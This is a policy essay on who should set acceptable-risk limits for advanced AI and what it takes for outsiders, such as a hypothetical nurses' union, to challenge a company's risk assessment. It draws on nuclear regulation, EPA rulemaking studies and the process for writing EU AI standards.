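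Nearly every company scored 0% on seeking public input or other outside guidance about its risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for referring to "relevant high-quality research" and to information shared through industry forums, neither of which involves asking the public.

SaferAI assessed only the companies' frameworks, so a company could have consulted people without getting credit for it. But outsiders can't check a consultation that nobody wrote down, so it would do little to make the company's risk limit legitimate. The scores could also be biased, because the researchers based their criteria on a risk management framework that they treat as an ideal, and SaferAI had helped to write one of the 12 frameworks it assessed, the Emirati company G42's. The researchers published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for bias.

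A company that sets its own risk limit can also change it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which already let the company consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had developed equally dangerous capabilities without them. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards are inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SaferAI's scores don't cover the new version, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic now seeks more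 outside guidance.

Risk limits that depend on competitors create a particular problem for the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that total risk may rise unnoticed as developers increasingly measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline such as a rival's model or their own previous one. If each new system is allowed to add 5% to the risk left by the one before, 15 releases could roughly double the risk (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08) without any single release looking alarming.

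The EU's Code of Practice restricts this freedom somewhat. Companies that sign it still choose their own criteria for accepting risk, but they must define these as measurable tiers and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin in case tests miss some of a system's capabilities or users get round the safeguards. For the main risks, though, the Code calls for tiers defined by capabilities, so a company can comply without saying what probability of harm it would accept.

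An AI company writes the first draft of its own risk limit. The European Commission can challenge the company's reasoning, which gives a public authority some say. In US aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit at one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, and manufacturers have to meet it.

### Whom the experts would put in charge

Specialists in AI policy mostly don't want companies to decide alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how strongly 166 experts agreed with 98 statements in autumn 2024, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest of all 98. Governments alone averaged −0.42. The experts preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected parties, at 1.08. They were neutral (−0.03)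 about governments setting the outer bounds while companies set individual thresholds, which is close to the EU's arrangement.

The experts were less keen on asking the general public. Input from academic institutions scored 1.43, from AI companies 1.12, from the people most affected 1.04 and from the public 0.66. Some warned that lay people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That worry is reasonable for capability thresholds, which the survey also covered, but less convincing for deciding how much risk to accept, where technical knowledge helps least. The respondents were also specialists, so it is not surprising that they valued specialists' input most.

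Schuett and colleagues also asked the experts how to justify a limit on risk. The experts gave similar, lukewarm support to expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis (about 0.6 each). They were neutral (−0.02) about *revealed preferences*, which means inferring what risk people accept from what they do, such as driving.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr used people's behaviour to infer how much risk they accept. He concluded that they accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. This method produces a figure without consulting the public. But a woman who drives to work on a dangerous road because there is no bus hasn't meaningfully agreed to the danger. For advanced AI, there is also very little behaviour to observe, because people can't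 choose how much risk of an AI-assisted attack to live with.

Another survey seems to support limits set by outsiders, though it asked a narrower question. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts, only 8% of whom worked in industry, about having a third party set limits that trigger an immediate halt when a system crosses them. Between 51% and 78%, depending on the type of risk, agreed that this would reduce the risk effectively. But Uuk and colleagues had told them to assume that the law required the measure and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The answers therefore show that many experts expect such limits to work under good conditions, but not who they think should set them.

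There is much less evidence about what the public would accept. Alongside the expert survey, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, ran an online consultation that anyone could join. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. The organisers advertised it by blog post, email and LinkedIn, and began by asking participants which publications on AI risk thresholds they had found useful, so the consultation was unlikely to reach a cross-section of society.

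No published survey seems to have measured what chance of an AI disaster a representative sample would accept, depending on the size of the disaster and the benefits offered in return. Such a survey would be hard to write, because few people have a settled view on whether a one in 10,000 chance of disaster is too much. Polls on whether people are worried about AI don't measure this, since a worried person may still accept some risk for a cure for cancer.

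### Can specialists report only the facts?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI safety frameworks don't adequately answer the old engineering question "How safe is safe enough?" They cite Starr, who thought risk analysis had to take account of public attitudes and values. His rule that technologists should go no further than quantifying the risk requires separating facts from values cleanly, and philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1950s about whether that is possible.

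Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient requires far more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

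An AI tester faces the same decision. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that her tests missed a dangerous ability. Writing "no dangerous capability found" might be fine if the worst outcome is cheating in online games, but reckless if someone could use the ability to make a nerve agent.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let others decide how to act on it. The same hypothesis may matter for many decisions in which a mistake would do very different amounts of harm, so no single standard of proof suits all of them. On this view, the tester should write "5%" and leave the regulator to decide whether that is too high.

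Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, so she must still have judged her evidence good enough. Jeffrey thought having a degree of belief was different from accepting a claim about it, and he may well be right. But this part of the dispute matters less than what happens before the scientist has a probability to report.

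Heather Douglas took up that earlier stage in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours, and a 1990 review sponsored by the paper industry found fewer than the original study had. Counting borderline slides as tumours can overstate the danger and leaving them out can understate it, so Douglas argued that pathologists should consider which mistake would do more harm.

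AI testers also have borderline cases. If a system gives a vague but partly correct answer about growing a pathogen, somebody has to decide whether it counts as help. Somebody also has to decide how many days to spend trying to get past the system's safeguards before concluding that they hold. Each of these choices can change the 5%, and a regulator who sees only the final figure won't know about them.

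Gregor Betz defended the older ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), arguing that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging. The pathologist, for example, could report a range that covers both readings of the doubtful slides. This works well for a single measurement but less well for a long chain of estimates. If a model multiplies five figures and each could be half or double the best guess, the result could be up to 32 times too high or too low. A decision-maker would probably ask for a narrower range, and whoever narrowed it would have to make the value judgement that hedging was supposed to avoid.

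Jeffrey's advice would still improve on current practice. Safety frameworks require a company to declare whether a system has reached a threshold, which is the kind of acceptance Rudner had in mind, and the company making the declaration wants to sell the system. If testers reported probabilities, someone else could apply the threshold. Douglas's argument gives outsiders a reason to ask for more than the probabilities, including the rules testers used for doubtful cases. In a later book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she held that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but must never take the place of evidence, so her argument doesn't allow testers to find whatever they like.

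### Is the public a good judge of risk?

Even if the limit is a matter of values, it doesn't follow that the public should set it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people often judge risks badly, partly because strong emotion makes them ignore probability. He has supported this with an experiment from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Participants would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would typically pay $1 and $18.

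If voters respond to AI disasters as those participants responded to shocks, they might demand nearly the same protection against a one-in-a-million danger as against a one-in-a-hundred one. Money spent on the smaller danger couldn't go to less dramatic problems that hurt more people. Sunstein wants governments to weigh costs and benefits with specialists' help, and to respect citizens' values without acting on their factual mistakes.

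The psychologist Paul Slovic interprets public fears more generously. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but their judgements of risk also depended on whether an accident could kill many people at once, whether those exposed had any control, and whether the activity threatened future generations. On Slovic's account, much of the gap between the rankings arose because the groups considered different things when judging risk.

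In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book, Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues went further and argued that people's beliefs about risk tend to fit their picture of a good society. Egalitarians readily believe that industry is dangerous, while people who prize individual freedom tend to doubt it. This applies to experts too. Slovic and others had found in *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992) that toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as less dangerous than those in universities did. *Fear of Democracy* concluded that treating public fears as errors can hide a real disagreement about how to live.

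Sunstein rightly answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that a belief can fit somebody's culture and still be false. If a town's residents fear a chemical plant because they wrongly think it leaks, their belief is false however sincere their egalitarianism is. Kahan's findings explain why people hold a belief, but a regulator still needs to know whether it is true.

With advanced AI, however, it is harder to tell whether the public or the experts are misjudging the risk. Slovic's experts could check their rankings against annual deaths, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Specialists disagree widely about the probabilities, and many of them work for the companies developing the technology. Sunstein's case for deferring to experts is therefore stronger for harms with good statistics, such as fraud, than for the catastrophes that dominate the safety frameworks.

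His own distinction between values and mistakes also leaves citizens plenty to decide. Without estimating the chance of an attack, they can say whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that each kill one, or whether a risk that others impose on them needs a stricter limit than one they choose. Organisers of citizens' panels on AI have tried to supply the facts first and then ask for such judgements.

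### The limits that nuclear regulators published

Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain had to answer the same question in the 1980s, and both published numbers.

In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that people living near a nuclear plant should bear no significant extra risk. Their chance of dying soon after a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their chance of dying in all other accidents, and their chance of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their chance from all other causes. About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first goal allowed one death a year for every 2 million people exposed. About two in 1,000 died of cancer each year, so the second allowed one in 500,000.

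Before adopting the goals, the commission held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, and began trying out a revised version in 1983. The 0.1% came from the commissioners' judgment that an increase of that size was not significant, rather than from a scientific finding. A resident without training could understand the comparison and ask why they hadn't chosen 0.01%.

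The inspector at the Sizewell B inquiry, a long public hearing on a proposed reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The executive responded with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after inviting comments. It set the maximum tolerable risk to a member of the public from any large industrial plant at a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year, about the risk of dying on British roads. It proposed a limit of one in 100,000 for a new nuclear station and regarded risks below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

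Between the upper and lower limits, an operator had to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. The executive distinguished *tolerating* a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk to gain a benefit, and they expect somebody to control it and reduce it where possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that one in 10,000 and one in a million are still the upper and lower limits in UK nuclear regulation. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported the same structure for AI, with an average of 1.25 for an upper limit, 0.91 for a lower one and 0.90 for a duty to reduce the risks in between.

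In both countries, a public body chose the limit, stated it as a probability and explained it in terms that people could compare with everyday life. No AI company's framework in SaferAI's study both states a limit as a probability and explains it in such terms. But neither regulator let the public make the decision. Officials wrote the drafts and could disregard the comments, and neither process asked people whether they wanted nuclear power at all.

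Regulators could copy this procedure for AI more easily than the numbers. The lower British limit works for a power station because the people most at risk live nearby. If an AI system exposed all 8 billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death each year, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year, which few people would call broadly acceptable. A limit for AI would need to cover the total harm as well as the risk to each person.

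The commission also left sabotage out of the American goals, explaining that it had no basis for measuring that risk. AI developers most need guidance on this kind of risk. Like sabotage, the misuse of AI depends on what hostile people decide to do, and misuse accounts for most of the harms that companies' thresholds cover.

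## What it takes to challenge a technical risk assessment

Suppose an AI company estimates that its new system will raise the number of ransomware attacks that shut down hospitals from 20 to 21 a year. That is within the company's limit, so it decides to release the system. A nurses' union suspects that the harm will be much greater. To dispute the estimate, the union has to obtain the risk assessment, understand it, find a weak assumption, produce its own evidence and get a hearing from somebody who can change the decision. Failing at any of these steps can end the challenge.

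### Obtaining the assessment

The union needs little money or skill to get the assessment, but it can see only what the company and the law allow. Under California's SB 53, large developers releasing a new model need only publish a summary of the required assessments, which they may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company sends its full report on a model to the European Commission and publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. In either place, the union would probably see only a summary, and only after the company had decided to go ahead.

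The tiered disclosure favoured at Jackson and colleagues' workshop would deliberately limit the public to a risk model's general findings, while trusted technical bodies would also get the detailed scenarios and numbers. How much each body received could depend on its security clearance or legal mandate.

The main reason is security. Suppose the company's risk model shows that most criminals fail because they can't get from an office computer to the patient records, and that the AI system raises their chance of success at that step from 5% to 30%. If the company published those figures, criminals would know to ask the system for help with that step. Security researchers face the same problem when they find a flaw in software, because a detailed warning helps people exploit the flaw as well as fix it.

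But the union can't dispute a number it never sees. Perhaps the company assumed that hospitals recover from an attack in two days. Nurses who have worked through one may know that it took three weeks, but they can't tell from a summary of "20 to 21 attacks" that anyone made the assumption. Security is a poor reason for withholding it, because criminals would gain little from learning it. A tiered system would limit outsiders less if it sorted details by how much they help an attacker, rather than reserving all detail for trusted bodies.

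Some workshop participants thought that sharing a model's structure would often be more useful than sharing its numbers, which tend to be more sensitive. From the structure, the union could at least see that the model has a variable for recovery time. Participants also pointed out that a developer may face lawsuits or bad publicity if it discloses a danger before anyone has a fix, and suggested legal protection for those who disclose in good faith. Without that protection, companies have a reason to keep even harmless details to themselves.

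### Understanding it

Having the full document may not be enough to challenge a risk assessment. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, the first large attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power stations. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method but called the study itself "inscrutable".

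The assessment was nearly a foot thick, with eleven appendices, no index and no continuous page numbers. Checking a calculation meant following it from the main report to one appendix and then another, often without reaching the end. About thirty pages on a single topic appeared twice, and another appendix referred readers to both copies without noting that they were identical.

The NRC chose all seven reviewers for their technical expertise, and they had a year and help from its staff. If the nurses' union hired an analyst at $1,000 a day and she needed three months, or about 60 working days, to understand a similar study, the union would spend about $60,000 before raising any objection.

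The study had a short executive summary, which the public and policy makers read far more than the rest. Lewis and colleagues found that it described the study poorly and didn't adequately convey how bad an accident could be or how uncertain the probabilities were. The summary compared deaths soon after a reactor accident with deaths from things like car crashes and hurricanes, leaving out people who would die of cancer years later. Critics of the draft had repeatedly asked the study's staff to label these figures "early fatalities", but the staff didn't. The Commission eventually disavowed the summary, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the affair.

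Tiered disclosure could easily repeat this mistake. Readers could compare the nuclear summary with the full study because the NRC had published both. If only trusted bodies have the full version, only they can tell whether the public summary is fair.

### Finding the weak assumption

Some errors take only arithmetic to find. Critics worried that radioactive material from a reactor accident could seep through the ground into a river. The study's staff replied that even in a fairly small river, with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet a second, the level of strontium-90 would stay well below the legal limit for drinking water.

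Lewis and colleagues checked this claim with the study's own numbers. A river of that size carries about 32 billion litres a day. Elsewhere the study gave a release of more than 100 curies of strontium-90 a day, which comes to about 3 billionths of a curie per litre. The legal maximum was 0.3 billionths, so the contamination would have been ten times the limit. A good school pupil could do this sum, but only with the release figure, and tiered disclosure might reserve that kind of parameter for trusted bodies.

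Finding other errors requires knowledge of how the technology works. During a serious fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, the last four pressure relief valves failed after five and a half hours. To estimate the chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was in a more dangerous state, the study's analysts treated the failures as random events with an average waiting time of 5.5 hours. Under that assumption, the chance of failure before 5.5 hours is 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

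The calculation is correct, but its assumption is wrong. The valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank and stopped working when the operators had used up the air. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just covered 250 miles on a full tank has roughly a one-in-seven chance of covering 500 on the next. Someone who knew the valves might have caught the error without training in probability, if somebody had explained the assumption behind the 63%.

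The nurses, similarly, know more than most modellers about what happens in a ward when the computers go down, but they need help to find where the model depends on that knowledge and whether it matters. If each attack harms patients for three weeks instead of two days, the harm from the extra attack could be about ten times as large. But if the company's limit covers only the number of attacks, correcting the duration won't change its decision.

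### Producing rival evidence

Pointing out a weak assumption may not be enough if the company replies that its figure is still the best available. The union then needs a better figure, and producing one is usually the most expensive step.

The Reactor Safety Study took three years and millions of dollars. Lewis and colleagues found that few organisations had the resources to review it properly, and that many of the country's qualified people worked for the reactor industry, which probably made some of them reluctant to criticise it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, still managed a full independent evaluation, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). The electricity companies' research institute, EPRI, also published reviews, and its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's figures were probably too pessimistic.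 Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the figures were too high or too low, but they found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. An outside group can spend a great deal on its own evidence and still only produce a disagreement between experts.

The cost of challenging an AI risk assessment depends heavily on the size of the effect in dispute. Suppose the union wants to run a trial in which half the participants attempt a simulated attack with the AI system and half attempt it without. If the company says the system makes no difference and the union thinks it raises the success rate from 20% to 50%, a trial with about 80 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If the union thinks the rate rises from 10% to 15%, it needs about 1,400 participants. At $300 per person for a day's work, participant payments would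 total $24,000 for the first trial and $420,000 for the second. Outsiders are therefore least able to afford trials that detect small increases, even though these can matter a great deal when there are many attackers.

The union also needs the right kind of access to the AI system. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, distinguish between letting people ask a model questions, inspect its workings, train it further and modify it. They warn that too little access can hold back safety research and too much can make misuse easier. Members of the public often have only a chat window. If the system refuses to help with a simulated attack, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or was blocked by a safeguard, which a determined criminal might get round. To find out, they would need a version without safeguards, which a company has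 good reasons not to hand out. They would also need it early enough to influence the decision to release the system.

Hiring specialists doesn't fully solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues report that people who understand both AI development and a field such as cybersecurity are rare, and the union would compete with AI companies to hire them.

### Getting a hearing

In principle, everyone in the United States has long had a say in technical regulations, because agencies publish draft rules, let anybody comment, and must consider the comments. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied who used this right for 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution from industry, issued between 1994 and 2009. Law students sorted the EPA's recorded contacts with outsiders by date, type and affiliation, and coded the significant changes between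 each draft and the final rule.

| Stage | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Average share of formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules on which they commented | 100% | 48% |

The largest gap between industry and small public groups came before the public had seen a draft. One company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page proposed regulation, full of technical data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really started work. A small charity that waited for the official comment period would respond to a text that industry had already helped to shape.

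Of the significant changes that the EPA made after the comment period, 83% weakened the rule. This figure is weaker evidence of influence than the table is of participation, because the students sometimes disagreed about how to code the changes and the count treats trivial and major changes alike. Some environmental groups may also have chosen not to participate because the law already required the EPA to base its limits on the cleanest plants.

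The imbalance was larger for the air rules than in some other areas of regulation. Wagner and colleagues cite a study of 40 rules from four agencies, in which business sent 57% of the comments and public-interest groups sent 6%. But the air rules may be a better guide to AI, because they were unusually technical and the regulator needed information that only the companies had.

Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) argues that excessive information can give companies more control over an agency's rules, which she calls *information capture*. An agency has to consider everything that people send it, and anyone who leaves out a point usually can't raise it in court later. Companies that can afford to send everything therefore do, and the agency defends itself by writing longer and more detailed rules. As the material accumulates, groups with few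 staff drop out, and the remaining companies gain more control over the result. None of this requires anyone to bribe an official or hide a document. Learner's *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2011) found her argument strong. He runs an environmental law centre and had seen the problem from the side that is usually short of staff.

On this account, demanding more disclosure can backfire. If an AI company answered the union's request with 10,000 pages of test results, it would be more open but perhaps harder to challenge.

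Groups can also challenge a rule in court, but Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts reviewed only 8% of the same 90 rules. Groups that skipped the comment stage could lose their chance to be heard. In 2004, a court refused to hear several objections to one of the air rules from Mossville Environmental Action Now and other groups, because they hadn't raised those objections in written comments to the EPA. Changes won at the comment stage may not last either. Wagner and colleagues describe a rule on wood preservatives that drew comments from 267 people and organisations, of which only three groups went on to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won changes to the draft but didn't join the lawsuit, which undid some of what they had gained.

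The Lewis review began differently. The NRC (1979) said it set up the group after letters from Morris Udall, chairman of the House committee on interior affairs, who had misgivings about the study, especially its summary. Outside critics had been making similar complaints, but few of them could write to a regulator with a committee chairman's authority.

### Windscale and Sizewell B

Britain gave objectors to nuclear projects something closer to a trial. In 1977, the judge Roger Parker spent 100 days hearing evidence on a plan to reprocess spent nuclear fuel at Windscale, in north-west England. Friends of the Earth and local groups could call their own expert witnesses and cross-examine those called by the developer, British Nuclear Fuels. Parker recommended approving the plant and rejected nearly all of the objectors' case.

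Brian Wynne, a sociologist who had taken part on the objectors' side, studied the inquiry in *Rationality and Ritual* (1982). He argued that Parker had treated the dispute as a search for facts, which a good judge could find by questioning witnesses. But many objectors were asking whether they could trust the nuclear industry and whether Britain should commit itself to this kind of energy. The inquiry had no good way to handle these questions, so it broke them up into technical claims and tested each one separately. Wynne thought the inquiry was partly a ritual that made a political commitment look like the outcome of reason.

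Wynne was a party to the dispute, so we should treat his account of Parker with some caution. Parker did consider whether Britain needed to reprocess the fuel at all, which is a broader question than most AI risk assessments address. But Wynne's argument doesn't depend on Parker having been unfair, because even a fair judge who asks only which technical claims are true will leave out objections that aren't technical claims.

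The inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk was much longer. It sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985, so attending every session would have taken a volunteer about a year and a half of full-time work. The state-owned electricity board that wanted the reactor could pay lawyers and engineers to attend, but the government refused to fund the objectors. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended building the reactor.

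The objectors lost both cases, but the hearings forced the developers to defend their assumptions in public, and Layfield's report led Britain's safety regulator to publish its guidelines on tolerable risk. The nurses' union would have fewer rights against an AI company, because neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 lets it cross-examine the company before a release. The AI Act lets businesses that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the Commission about its developer. Ordinary people can complain to national authorities about breaches of the Act, but the Commission supervises the developers of these models. SB 53 requires California to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, so the nurses could complain after something had gone wrong.

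### Can independent experts act for the public?

One could reply that the nurses shouldn't have to do any of this. Airline passengers rely on inspectors to check the engines. If independent experts examine an AI company's risk assessment, the public could get most of the benefits of a challenge without having to mount one, and dangerous details could stay secret.

The Lewis review is good evidence for this view. The NRC picked reviewers with a wide range of opinions about nuclear safety, and Lewis reported that the commissioners never tried to influence them. They found errors that few members of the public could have found, and published their disagreements. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, added a note doubting that the study's method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were as rare as the study claimed.

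However, the reviewers stuck to technical questions. They complained that "social commentary" from both sides about whether nuclear power was acceptable had corrupted the technical review of the study, and they recommended keeping the two apart. That is sensible advice for checking a calculation, but it means that someone other than the expert reviewers has to hear from people who object that the model measures the wrong thing, or that nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

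Independence also depends on who hires the experts. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that the same organisation shouldn't sell services to a developer and then audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment of evaluators, which would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that outsiders can contest a company's decisions only if they can organise, power over the decisions is divided, and they have information that the company doesn't control. An evaluator whom the company picks, and who reports only to the company, neither divides that power nor gives outsiders such information.

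Most arrangements under discussion in 2026 leave the company with a good deal of control. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Embedded evaluators could avoid the worst problems of access, because they could test a system before its release and without its safeguards. Their ability to act for the nurses would depend on whether the company could dismiss them, whether they could publish their findings without its permission, and whether they had to answer questions from outside the company. A voluntary pledge gives the nurses no right to independent evaluators or to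 answers from them.

Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so if an auditor's report stayed secret, the nurses couldn't use the accord to get a court to order its release.

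Two California bills from 2025 would have given the state a larger role. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it early that year, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI systems. They would have reported combined results each year to the attorney general and the legislature, so an outsider might have learned how the certified systems had done overall but not why a particular one had passed. The bill would also have given developers of certified systems some protection from lawsuits by people the systems had harmed. For the nurses, this could have been worse than no certification, because it would have weakened their position in court without giving them a say in the assessment.

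AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, required auditors to register with a state agency and to give their reports to the company they had audited. Anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. That would help the nurses if an auditor had lied, but not if an honest auditor had accepted the assumption that hospitals recover in two days.

The EU gives experts a more independent position. Under the AI Act, the Commission, rather than the companies, selects a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can alert the Commission when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which can lead the Commission to investigate. But the alert doesn't go to the public, and the Act gives affected people no right to ask the panel questions.

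Expert reviewers could pursue outsiders' questions without giving away secrets. At Sizewell, Layfield had his own barrister, Henry Brooke, who could question witnesses on points the other parties hadn't covered. An AI evaluator with a similar duty could ask the company how long it assumed hospitals take to recover, compare the answer with what the nurses said, and publish whether the difference changed the result. The nurses wouldn't need to know which step of the attack the AI system made easier.

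## Who writes the EU's technical rules for AI

In the EU, private standards organisations write many of the rules that tell every company what to assess. A nurses' union that disputes one company's risk assessment has to start again with the next, so it would gain more by changing those rules.

Companies that sell *high-risk systems*, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, can look to *harmonised standards* for the details of what the AI Act requires. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can look to the Code of Practice instead. The Code bears more directly on the most advanced AI, but harmonised standards may come to matter for that AI too, because the Act lets developers rely on the Code only until such standards exist for general-purpose models.

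### From a law to a standard

The Act states many of its requirements in general terms. For instance, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act gives no figure for this. The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985, with legislators setting the essential requirements and standards bodies supplying the technical details.

The European Commission described the procedure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then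 vote on it. If the Commission finds that the standard meets the Act's requirements, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the Act the standard covers. Companies that don't follow it must show that they comply in some other way.

Suppose a charity for disabled jobseekers worries that hiring software will reject people with gaps in their work history. It could try to intervene at every stage, but it would never have a vote of its own at European level.

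| Stage | Who decides | What the charity could do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, after consulting recognised interest groups | Lobby the Commission or one of those groups |
| Drafting | Working groups of JTC 21, by consensus | Send an expert through a national standards body |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which collect the comments | Comment on the finished draft |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Try to influence its own country's position |
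| Citation | The Commission | Ask a government or the European Parliament to object afterwards |

The Commission has less control over the drafting of standards than over the start and end of the process. Seven of its officials were registered observers in JTC 21 in early 2026. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. The Commission holds that it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text matches the law and the drafters followed the procedure.

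The European Commission had earlier told a campaign group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In the letter that opened her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found this hard to reconcile with the case law. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016, in a dispute over building materials in Ireland, that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them in detail. After her letter, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting.

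### How a question of rights becomes a technical one

Harmonised standards used to deal with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them to show that a product respects fundamental rights, according to the researchers Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites them in *Bias baked in*, its January 2025 investigation of JTC 21.

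A hypothetical example shows why rights are harder to standardise than flammability. An employer wants people with two years of recent work experience. Of 1,000 applicants without a disability, 400 have it. Of 1,000 disabled applicants, 300 do, because some lost years of work to illness. Hiring software that shortlists these 700 people applies the employer's rule correctly, but it selects 40% of the applicants without a disability and 30% of the disabled applicants.

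The software passes if the standard tests for mistakes, but fails if the standard requires the shortlisting rate for disabled applicants to be at least 80% of the rate for everyone else, a rule of thumb from American employment law. Its 30% rate for disabled applicants is only 75% of the 40% rate for others, and it would have to shortlist 20 more disabled applicants to pass. An engineer can run either test, but choosing between them means deciding whether an employer should make allowances for illness. Courts normally settle such questions in public, after hearing both sides.

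Under the European Commission's checklist for assessing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting the law. Together, these criteria make it awkward to set a threshold. A fixed minimum of 80% would satisfy the first, but whoever chose that number would in effect be interpreting the AI Act's requirements on bias.

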